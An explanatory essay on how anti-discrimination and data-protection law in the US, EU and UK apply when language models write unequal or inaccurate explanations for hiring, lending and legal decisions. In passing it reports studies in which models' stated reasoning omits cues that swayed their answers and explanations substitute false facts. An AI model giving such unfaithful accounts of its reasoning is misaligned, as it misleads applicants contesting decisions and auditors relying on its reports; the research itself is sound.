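# Anti-discrimination law and unequal explanations from language models in hiring, lending and legal decisions

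## Background: two kinds of discrimination and the explanations that language models write

Anti-discrimination law limits how employers, lenders and public bodies may treat people who share a protected trait, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. People who share such a trait form a protected group. Most of this law developed around decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a promotion. Organisations now use language models, which generate text in response to a written prompt, to write the reasons given for those decisions. These reasons can be better for one group than for another even when the decision is the same.

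*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) gives a simple example of this. Two people, here called Todd and Latoya, apply for the same job with identical qualifications. Most American readers would take Todd's name for a White man's and Latoya's for a Black woman's. The employer's hiring system rejects both. For Todd, it writes that the role needs experience of leading cross-functional work, that his application does not clearly show any, and that the employer should reconsider him once he has addressed this. For Latoya, it writes, "This candidate does not appear to meet the current requirements."

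Veldanda invented this pair, but he saw something similar in his tests. Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about a person from one group and several paragraphs about the same scenario with a different name in it.

Latoya did not lose a job that Todd got, so it is not obvious that she has a legal claim. Much depends on facts missing from the two texts, starting with who or what made the decision.

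### How a language model comes to write the reasons

Sometimes the model makes the recommendation itself, as when a recruiter gives it résumés and asks for scores, a shortlist and a rationale. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on scoring and shortlisting anonymised résumés in a Singaporean setting. The results still differed by ethnicity and gender, because the languages people listed hinted at their ethnicity and their hobbies hinted at their gender. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably shrink these differences, and may have widened them in some models. A rationale given with a score is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason produced the score.

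A model may also put another model's output into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, built this kind of pipeline for credit, promotion, remedial schooling and law school admission. It works in steps:

1. A random forest, a conventional statistical model that works on tables of data, predicts a risk, such as the risk that a borrower will default. A high enough risk means rejection.
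2. SHAP, a standard method for attributing a prediction to its inputs, assigns each input a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down.
3. The language model receives the applicant's profile and the three inputs with the largest SHAP numbers, and turns them into a short account for the applicant.

In one explanation, the main reason given for rejecting a borrower was the loan's 48-month term, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The language model in this arrangement cannot change the decision, but it can get the reasons wrong or give some people fuller reasons than others. It also needs the applicant's actual details to write a coherent explanation, so it receives facts that correlate with race or sex even when the lender excludes race and sex from the prediction.

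In other cases, a person has already decided and wants the model to write up the decision. For example, a manager who has turned Latoya down asks for a few lines to put in the file. Veldanda's experiment copies this situation with 80 prompt templates spread over hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgment. Each template fixes the outcome and asks only for an explanation. Unless the manager supplies the real reasons, the model has only the outcome and the applicant's details, and it writes reasons that would fit.

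Real workplaces probably mix these arrangements. A recruiter may accept a model's ranking without much thought and then ask the same model to write the rejection letters. Anyone who finds a difference like the one between Todd's text and Latoya's should still work out which arrangement produced it, since a model that only wrote up a finished decision cannot have caused it.

The text's effect also depends on who reads it and when. If a hiring manager reads it before deciding, it serves as decision support. Latoya's curt line may be enough for the manager to reject her, while Todd's may prompt a second look. If the applicant reads it afterwards, it comes too late to change that rejection, though Van den Bulck and colleagues note that people often rely mainly on such texts to understand and contest a decision. An auditor or regulator can compare hundreds of them and find a pattern that no single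 applicant could see. A court reads the text last, as evidence of why the employer acted as it did, which is awkward if whoever wrote the reasons did not make the decision.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer throws away every application from a woman. The main federal statute on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. It forbids employers to refuse to hire people, or to discriminate in the terms and conditions of their employment, "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin".

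Disparate impact occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule disadvantages a protected group much more than others, and the employer has no adequate justification for it. An example would be a minimum height of 180 centimetres for office work, which does not mention sex but would exclude nearly all women.

EU and UK law make much the same distinction, calling the two kinds direct and indirect discrimination. The EU's race equality directive, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" let a claimant rely on a hypothetical comparison when there is no real person to compare with. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would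 put people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A second directive from the same year uses the same two definitions for other grounds, including religion, as Better Regulation's *Concept of discrimination* (2000) sets out.

Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics and defines direct discrimination in much the same way as European law. To prove indirect discrimination, a claimant ordinarily has to show that a rule disadvantages a group with a protected characteristic and puts the claimant at the same disadvantage. The defendant is not liable if it shows that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes in Britain, describes indirect discrimination as a policy that applies to everybody but leaves some people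 worse off because of a protected characteristic.

The available defences depend largely on which kind of discrimination is claimed. Under Title VII, an employer can use business necessity to defend a neutral rule, but not to defend intentional discrimination. The *Equality Act 2010* likewise allows a proportionality defence for indirect discrimination, but allows it for direct discrimination only when the protected characteristic is age. There are other narrow exceptions, such as for jobs where a particular religion or sex is a genuine requirement.

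Latoya's case could be either kind of discrimination. If the model wrote only one line about her because of her name, that looks like disparate treatment. If it writes one line about anyone with a career break, including Todd, and more women than men have career breaks, that points towards disparate impact. Her name also signals both race and sex, which makes her case harder to fit into statutes that list traits one by one. The *Equality Act 2010* has a section on discrimination because of two characteristics combined, but no government has brought it into force.

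### Griggs and the three stages of an impact claim

The legal doctrine of disparate impact goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). At its plant in North Carolina, Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job above the lowest tier. White applicants met these requirements far more often than Black applicants, and the Court attributed the difference to the inferior education Black residents had received in segregated schools. In a 2026 briefing for the Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition, the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains defends the doctrine and notes that the company introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect.

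The lower courts nonetheless found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding. It asked whether the requirements had anything to do with the work. The company had never seriously studied this. A vice president testified that management had expected the requirements to improve the workforce in general. Employees without a diploma were already doing the same jobs satisfactorily. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, said that Title VII prohibits "practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation". He added that an employer's good intentions do not excuse a requirement that works against a minority group and does not measure ability to do the job.

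For twenty years the doctrine rested on the Court's reading of Title VII, which did not state it explicitly. In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove*, and Congress responded with the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*. One of the Act's stated purposes was to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs*. It added a subsection to Title VII that sets out the claim and what each side must prove. That text still stands, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the doctrine as far as possible. The Supreme Court is also about to review the role of impact evidence in a school admissions case, as Law360 reports in *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

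An impact claim under Title VII has three stages. The claimant first identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups, which establishes a prima facie case. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose. EU law shifts the burden in a similar way once the claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Its definition of indirect discrimination has no separate stage for alternatives, but it is hard for a defendant to show that a rule is necessary if a milder one would achieve the same aim.

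### A fair decision, a faithful explanation and an equal explanation

*Griggs* concerned whether a decision was fair. When a decision comes with an explanation, we can also ask whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the decision, and whether it is equally good for each group. People who audit these systems often treat these three questions as one.

Faithfulness needs the most care, because the way to check it depends on who or what made the decision. When a language model puts SHAP numbers into words, an auditor can compare the text with the numbers and count the errors. When a person made the decision, only that person can supply the reasons to compare the explanation with. When the language model made the recommendation itself, nobody can observe the true cause directly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to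 add a cue to the prompt, check whether it changes the answer, and see whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the cue, which it often does not.

Models can be very uneven in what they leave out of their explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with planted hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave models hiring, loan and university admissions cases and found that race or gender swayed some of the decisions without appearing in the written reasoning. The effects were small, around 3–5%. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead.

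Any one of the three can fail while the other two hold. If Duke Power had written to each worker it turned down, "You do not have a high school diploma," every letter would have been true, and as informative for Black workers as for White ones. The diploma requirement would still have been unlawful.

Now suppose the hiring system rejected Todd and Latoya for a lawful reason, such as applying after the deadline, but told both, at the same length, that they lacked leadership experience. They would have little basis for a discrimination claim, but they wouldn't know the real reason for their rejection, and both might waste a year gaining experience that had no bearing on it.

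The remaining case is the original example, in which both rejections may be fair and both texts accurate as far as they go, yet Latoya gets almost nothing she can use. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured a version of this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which described the direction and ranking of the SHAP inputs more accurately than any other model they tried. When they disclosed race, its explanations for non-white law school applicants covered 14.7% of the secondary details in the file, compared with 28.0% when they withheld it. This was partly because the model more often filled its limited space with assurances to these applicants that their race had played no role.

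The questions are separate, but a failure on one can cause a failure on another. In the same study, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, explained to employees in Saudi Arabia why they had been refused promotion. One to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, yet the model presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because a short record sounds like a weakness. The mistake did not depend on whether the prompt labelled an employee young or old. But 53% of the women and 26% of the men had experience in that range, so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The two most expensive models in the study showed no such gap, mainly because they rarely made the mistake.

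## Deciding whether an unequal explanation is a legal harm

The women who got the wrong main reason from GPT-4o mini were worse informed than the men, but that alone does not break any law. Anti-discrimination statutes forbid treating people worse in particular matters, such as hiring, pay or credit. So anyone who measures a gap in explanations has to say what the worse-treated group lost because of it.

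An unequal explanation may have affected an applicant in two main ways. It may have persuaded the decision-maker to deny her a job or loan, or it may have left her without reasons that would help her challenge the decision or do better next time. Losing a job is plainly a legal harm, but it is hard to prove that the explanation caused it. Proving that she received poor reasons is much easier, though it is less clear that the law treats this as a harm.

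### When the text sways the person who decides

People follow biased recommendations closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-status and half low-status. Each scenario had five male candidates: two White men, two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one man who was clearly unqualified. The researchers had checked beforehand that the four qualified candidates had work histories of similar quality. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

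Without any AI advice, participants favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the simulated AI moderately favoured White candidates, and to 90% when it recommended only White candidates. When it recommended only the non-White candidates, participants favoured White ones 9% of the time. The moderate bias was based on how three real language models had ranked such résumés, and at that level the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. The advice often swayed even people who rated it as poor, and hiring experience made no detectable difference.

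These were paid online participants working under time pressure, and most had done little hiring. But professionals may not do much better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. According to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one that was not. The fairer AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

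All of this concerns recommendations without explanations. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured how much more often people agree with an AI's recommendation when they also see its reasoning. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and made each decision twice, before and after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half of the experiment, participants also knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and they knew that the AI didn't. This fit was the best single predictor of who should be hired. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning.

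So people deferred somewhat more when they were given reasons, but longer reasons had no further effect. Latoya's single line contains no reasons, so it resembles the condition in which people deferred least. A hiring manager could find Todd's rejection more convincing because his full paragraph includes reasons for it. But it also includes a recommendation to reconsider him, which should help him if anyone acts on it. The effect could go in either direction, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the group with shorter texts does worse.

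*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped reviewers notice bias when a system used a protected trait directly, but not when it used a proxy, meaning an innocuous-looking fact that correlates with the trait. The paper suggests that explanations may help people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them. Proxies are the more common problem, since most employers and lenders already keep race and sex out of their models.

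None of these experiments held the recommendation fixed and gave reviewers a better explanation for one group than for another. We have good evidence that a biased recommendation changes decisions, and some evidence that adding reasons makes people defer more. We have much less evidence about the effect of a worse explanation with the same recommendation. An auditor could test this directly by giving the company's reviewers identical files with the two kinds of explanation and comparing their decisions.

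The company's records also matter because they can show whether the explanation influenced the decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can ignore the AI's suggested candidates and search the database themselves. If an employer's logs show that managers open the model's explanation before deciding and rarely depart from it, a claimant can plausibly argue that it led to her rejection. She has to base her claim on a different harm if the logs show that the model wrote the explanation after the manager had already rejected her.

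### European rights to an explanation

That different harm is easiest to state when the law entitles the applicant to reasons. In the United States, lenders must give reasons in adverse action notices, but no general federal law requires private employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. EU anti-discrimination law does not require employers to give reasons either. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the equality directives do not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence against it.

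The broader European rights come from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply for contracts, decisions that legislation authorises and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

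In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to get around the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the agency had reached the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

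The same reasoning probably covers a vendor's language model that scores job applicants, if employers rely heavily on its scores. Experiments like the one by Wilson and colleagues suggest that many reviewers rely heavily on such scores, although a court would want evidence about the particular employer. The Court has not said exactly how much independent thought a reviewer must give a case for the decision to fall outside Article 22.

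*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must submit that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

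This standard requires an explanation to be faithful as well as full. Latoya's single line falls short of it, and Todd's longer text would too if a lack of leadership experience did not cause his rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini told some employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and based part of its explanation on that claim. It replaced facts in this way in 6 of 38 cases when it was given the protected traits, and in 20 of 38 when the researchers withheld them. An employee contesting such a decision would start by arguing about the wrong issue.

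UK law has moved away from the EU position. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that permit most solely automated decisions. The organisation must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider them but do not have to follow them.

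### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right is of little use to Latoya if a manager really did weigh her application and treated the model's output as one factor among several. The EU's AI Act tries to cover this situation. Its Article 86, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives a right to an explanation under these conditions:

- A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, took the decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk AI system.
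- The system's use appears in Annex III of the Act. This covers hiring, credit scoring and some uses by courts, among others. Article 86 excludes one of the Annex's categories, critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right, and no EU or national law makes an exception.

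The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers decisions a human makes with AI support.

Article 86 does not apply if a manager decides alone and then asks a language model to write up the reasons, because she did not base the decision on the model's output. But if a lender uses a language model to put SHAP numbers into words, its credit-scoring system is the kind that Annex III lists, and the model's text may be the lender's entire attempt to provide the explanation that Article 86 requires. If so, a worse text for one group would mean that the lender meets its duty to some applicants but not to others. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right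 to an explanation is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already has an equivalent.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

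Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the amending regulation did not change it. *Article 86*, the reprint at artificialintelligenceact.eu, still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The right therefore probably exists formally but applies to no system until December 2027, although one could argue that the list in Annex III is enough by itself. A claimant today would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

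Many systems will remain exempt even after that date, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system marketed before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The preamble to the amending regulation extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A private employer could therefore start using a 2027 hiring tool in 2029 and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86, as long as the vendor had not significantly redesigned it. A vendor that replaces the underlying language model may well lose the exemption, but the regulation has no explicit rule on this.

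Article 13 of the AI Act obliges companies that build high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as Latoya's employer, to interpret the output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). For Annex III uses, it applies from December 2027. It gives Latoya no rights, though a vendor's failure to comply might explain why her employer had so little to tell her. Some writing on the subject locates the right to an explanation in this article instead. Veldanda, for example, wrongly writes that it requires justifications sufficient to understand and contest decisions, and that full enforcement begins in August 2026.

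A breach of any of these rights to reasons is not automatically discrimination. A lender that sends everyone the same useless explanation may breach everyone's GDPR rights equally. But if it gives men adequate reasons and women inadequate ones, the women have lost something the law entitled them to, which makes it much easier to argue that they suffered a disadvantage.

### Whether worse wording is enough by itself

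Now suppose the text did not affect the decision and nobody owed Latoya reasons. She can still complain that the employer treated her worse than Todd when it wrote to them. Whether this is enough depends on the wording of the statute, which varies a good deal from one statute to another.

Title VII forbids discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". For a long time, many courts dismissed claims under this provision unless the harm was significant. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, worked in an intelligence unit until a new commander replaced her with a man and the department transferred her to a uniformed job. She kept her rank and pay but lost her take-home car, regular hours and status with an FBI task force. The Court held that she had to show only "some harm respecting an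 identifiable term or condition of employment".

*Muldrow* helps employees more than applicants. If an employee asks why she missed a promotion and gets a curt or inaccurate answer, while her male colleagues get useful advice, she can argue that feedback is one of the conditions or privileges of her job. *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984) supports her, because the Court said that a benefit of employment "may not be doled out in a discriminatory fashion", even if the employer could have chosen not to offer it.

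Latoya has no job with the company, so she has no existing term or condition of employment to point to. She would probably rely on another part of Title VII, which forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities". A cold tone hardly does that. But only Todd's text recommended reconsidering the applicant, and this matters more to her claim than the number of words. If the company acts on such notes, or if applicants who receive them reapply more often and succeed, then Todd's text gave him an opportunity that Latoya's did not give her.

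The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is broader. It forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction". Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favourably than others, and defines a credit transaction to include every aspect of an applicant's dealings with the lender over an application. The official commentary on the regulation has long listed giving more comprehensive information to men than to similarly placed women as an example of disparate treatment, which is very close to an unequal explanation. If Todd and Latoya had applied for loans, Latoya would not need to show that a better explanation would have got her the money.

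Britain's Equality Act also treats the two settings differently. Service providers, including lenders, must not subject a customer to a "detriment" because of a protected characteristic. If a provider gives someone a service of lower quality than it usually offers the public, the Act treats that as a failure to provide the service. A bank that normally explains its refusals carefully but sends Black applicants one dismissive line fits this description well.

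The Act protects existing employees against "any other detriment", but its list of protections for job applicants omits those words. An applicant's claim must concern the arrangements for deciding whom to hire, the terms of an offer, or the refusal to offer the job. An employer that sends an explanation after a final decision has arguably finished with those arrangements, but it has not if it uses the explanation to decide whom to invite back.

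The threshold for "detriment" itself is fairly low. The House of Lords held in *Shamoon* (2003) that a worker suffers a detriment if a reasonable worker would or might feel disadvantaged in the circumstances. She need not have lost any money, but an unjustified sense of grievance is not enough.

Van den Bulck and colleagues collected examples that suggest where a court might draw this line. They borrow a distinction between allocational harm, where a group gets fewer resources or opportunities, and representational harm, where a text reinforces a stereotype or persistently describes a group more negatively. When GPT-4.1 explained to children why they needed remedial classes, its texts to boys were slightly less positive than its texts to girls. They scored 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls on a scale from –1 to 1 based on counts of positive and negative words. It is hard to imagine a reasonable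 boy feeling disadvantaged by this difference, even if he saw both texts.

When the prompt labelled a student's health as bad, the share of GPT-4o mini's texts that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. Nearly half of the texts that mentioned it said it had affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. A student who is falsely told that a disability counted against her has a real complaint about the text, whether or not the decision was fair.

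### If the decision would have been the same anyway

In most of these disputes, the employer or lender will say that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, but this does not always defeat a claim. Under Title VII, a claimant can prove a violation by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor in an employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer then proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, the court cannot award damages or order it to hire the claimant, but it can still declare the practice unlawful, restrict it in future and award legal fees.

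This helps Latoya if her name influenced the rejection. It does not obviously help her if her name influenced only the letter, because she then has to persuade the court that writing to rejected applicants is itself an employment practice. That argument is reasonable if the company uses its letters to encourage some people to reapply, but weak if it sends them as a courtesy.

There are also wider reasons to hold organisations liable. A group that regularly gets less useful reasons for decisions will find it harder to correct mistakes and prepare for the next application. Over thousands of decisions, this could affect who gets jobs and loans, even if no single decision would have changed. Some judges also regard unequal treatment as an injury in itself. In *Muldrow*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but wrote separately that a discriminatory transfer is itself a harm, so the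 claimant should not have to show anything further. The Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in *Feryn* (2008), where a Belgian employer had said publicly that it would not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin. The Court found direct discrimination without any identifiable victim, partly because such statements deter people from applying.

The first argument against liability is that many of these texts have little effect. American federal courts require a concrete injury before they will hear a claim for damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the inaccurate files only for the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses, because the false statements about the others had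 stayed in its files. By the same reasoning, an unflattering paragraph that nobody opened would not be a concrete injury.

Liability could also make explanations worse. An employer that fears a claim over every difference in wording can protect itself by sending everyone the line Latoya received. Applicants would then get equal explanations, but none would be better off. This objection is stronger in American hiring, where employers can usually decline to explain, than in lending or under the GDPR, where the law requires a useful explanation.

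The claim is strongest where the statute covers the communication itself, as in American and British lending, or where the applicant had a right to adequate reasons and her group got them less often. An employee who depends on feedback also has a fair case after *Muldrow*. A rejected job applicant who can show only that her letter was shorter or colder than someone else's will probably lose in the United States and may well lose in Britain. Her case would be stronger with evidence that someone read the explanation before deciding, or that a better explanation would have given her another chance.

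## Which laws forbid unintended discriminatory effects

Suppose a bank in New Jersey uses a language model to explain its decisions on job applications, mortgages and car loans. The model writes one line to anyone with a career break and a full paragraph to everyone else. It treats men and women with career breaks alike, and nobody at the bank intended the difference, but most applicants with career breaks are women. Some laws forbid such an effect unless the bank can justify it. Under other laws, the women have a claim only if the bank treated them worse because they are women.

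Which law applies depends on where the bank made the decision, what the decision was about, and which trait the worse-treated applicants share. In the United States it also depends on who is suing, because since 2025 federal agencies have stopped bringing many claims that individuals can still bring.

### What the American statutes cover

The bank's job applicants can use section 703(k) of Title VII, the disparate impact subsection that Congress added in 1991. They do not have to prove intent, but federal law reserves compensatory and punitive damages for victims of intentional discrimination. An applicant who wins a disparate impact claim therefore usually gets back pay and an order to change the practice. If she lost only a useful explanation and not the job, there may be no back pay to award.

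The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), Jackson, Mississippi, had given proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, most of whom were younger. The Supreme Court held that the older officers could bring an impact claim without proving intent. They still lost, because the city had wanted to match the pay of nearby police forces. The Court accepted this as a "reasonable factor other than age", which is an easier defence under the Act than business necessity.

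Two federal appeals courts, one covering Illinois and the other Georgia, have since held that job applicants cannot bring impact claims under this Act because the relevant provision refers to an employer's "employees". A 55-year-old applicant in Chicago who receives a worse explanation because she graduated decades ago must therefore show that the employer treated her worse because of her age, or find a state law that helps her.

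The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that screen out or tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. A single disabled applicant can bring this claim without group statistics, because the Act covers criteria that screen out "an individual" as well as a class.

The Fair Housing Act applies to mortgages and prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or having children, but not age. In the leading case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit complained that the state had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in White suburbs. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the Act allows disparate impact claims (summarised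 in Constitutional Law Reporter's *Court Confirms Disparate Impact Claims Allowed Under Fair Housing Act*). The majority relied partly on the Act's ban on making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which concerns an action's result rather than its motive.

The Court also limited these claims. A claimant must connect a statistical disparity to a particular policy, and defendants must have room to explain the valid interests their policies serve. In January 2026 the Court declined to review a mortgage discrimination case in which the petition challenged a lower court's approach to disparate impact, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). That left the lower court's decision standing, though declining to hear a case does not mean the Court agrees with the result.

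The law is much less certain for the car loans, which come under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act covers every kind of credit and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex, age and several other traits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it also forbids unintended discriminatory effects. For almost fifty years the Court had little need to, because Regulation B recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*.

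### How federal agencies turned against effects claims

President Trump's April 2025 order against the doctrine, Executive Order 14281, could not amend any statute, but it changed what agencies do. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, within about a month the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had dropped its pending disparate impact cases and cut funding for state agencies that brought similar ones. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects from its rules under Title VI, the statute that covers organisations receiving federal money.

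The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B, then changed the rules for credit. It published a new version of the regulation on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the Bureau removed every reference to the effects test and stated that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. A lender still breaks the law if it uses a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected trait, intending to help or harm a group. The New Jersey bank would therefore be liable if it had told the model to be brief about career breaks in order to disadvantage women, but on the Bureau's reading it is not liable if nobody intended the pattern.

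The Bureau also narrowed a rule against discouraging people from applying for credit. The rule now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants. It forbids those that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Cooley gives the example of telling a retired person "don't bother applying". A model's rejection letter is directed at an applicant, so the rule could still forbid one that implied people of the applicant's age need not try again. A letter that was merely shorter than other people's would probably not break the rule.

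Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the new regulation. The first suit, set out in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), reached the federal court in Washington, D.C. on 27 May. The Alliance's fellow plaintiffs include SolasAI, a company whose software finds and reduces bias in credit models, and which says that it has lost work because of the change. They make several arguments about what Congress meant:

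- When Congress expanded the Act in 1976, the Senate's report cited *Griggs*.
- The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B, recognised the effects test in 1977, and Congress left it alone in later amendments.
- In 1995 and 1997, Congress considered bills that would have restricted the Act to intentional discrimination, and passed neither.

The plaintiffs also argue that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, lacks the legal authority to issue rules. The Bureau says the best reading of the text settles the matter, so it did not need to consider the Act's purpose.

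The plaintiffs' argument from the text seems weaker than their argument from history. They point out that "on the basis of" also appears in *Griggs*, but there it was the Court's phrase, not the statute's. In *Smith* and *Inclusive Communities*, the Court relied on broader statutory wording that the credit act lacks. But Congress itself wrote of "a disparate impact on the basis of race" in section 703(k), so the phrase does not have to imply intent. Today's Supreme Court usually gives more weight to text than to legislative history, which probably favours the Bureau.

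The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They challenge the end of the effects test, the narrower rule on discouragement and new restrictions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the legal battle as ongoing, and neither court appears to have ruled yet, so the new regulation remains in force.

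### The constitutional argument against effects liability

In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes disparate treatment over disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may be biased. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, had already asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on 9 June that they were not.

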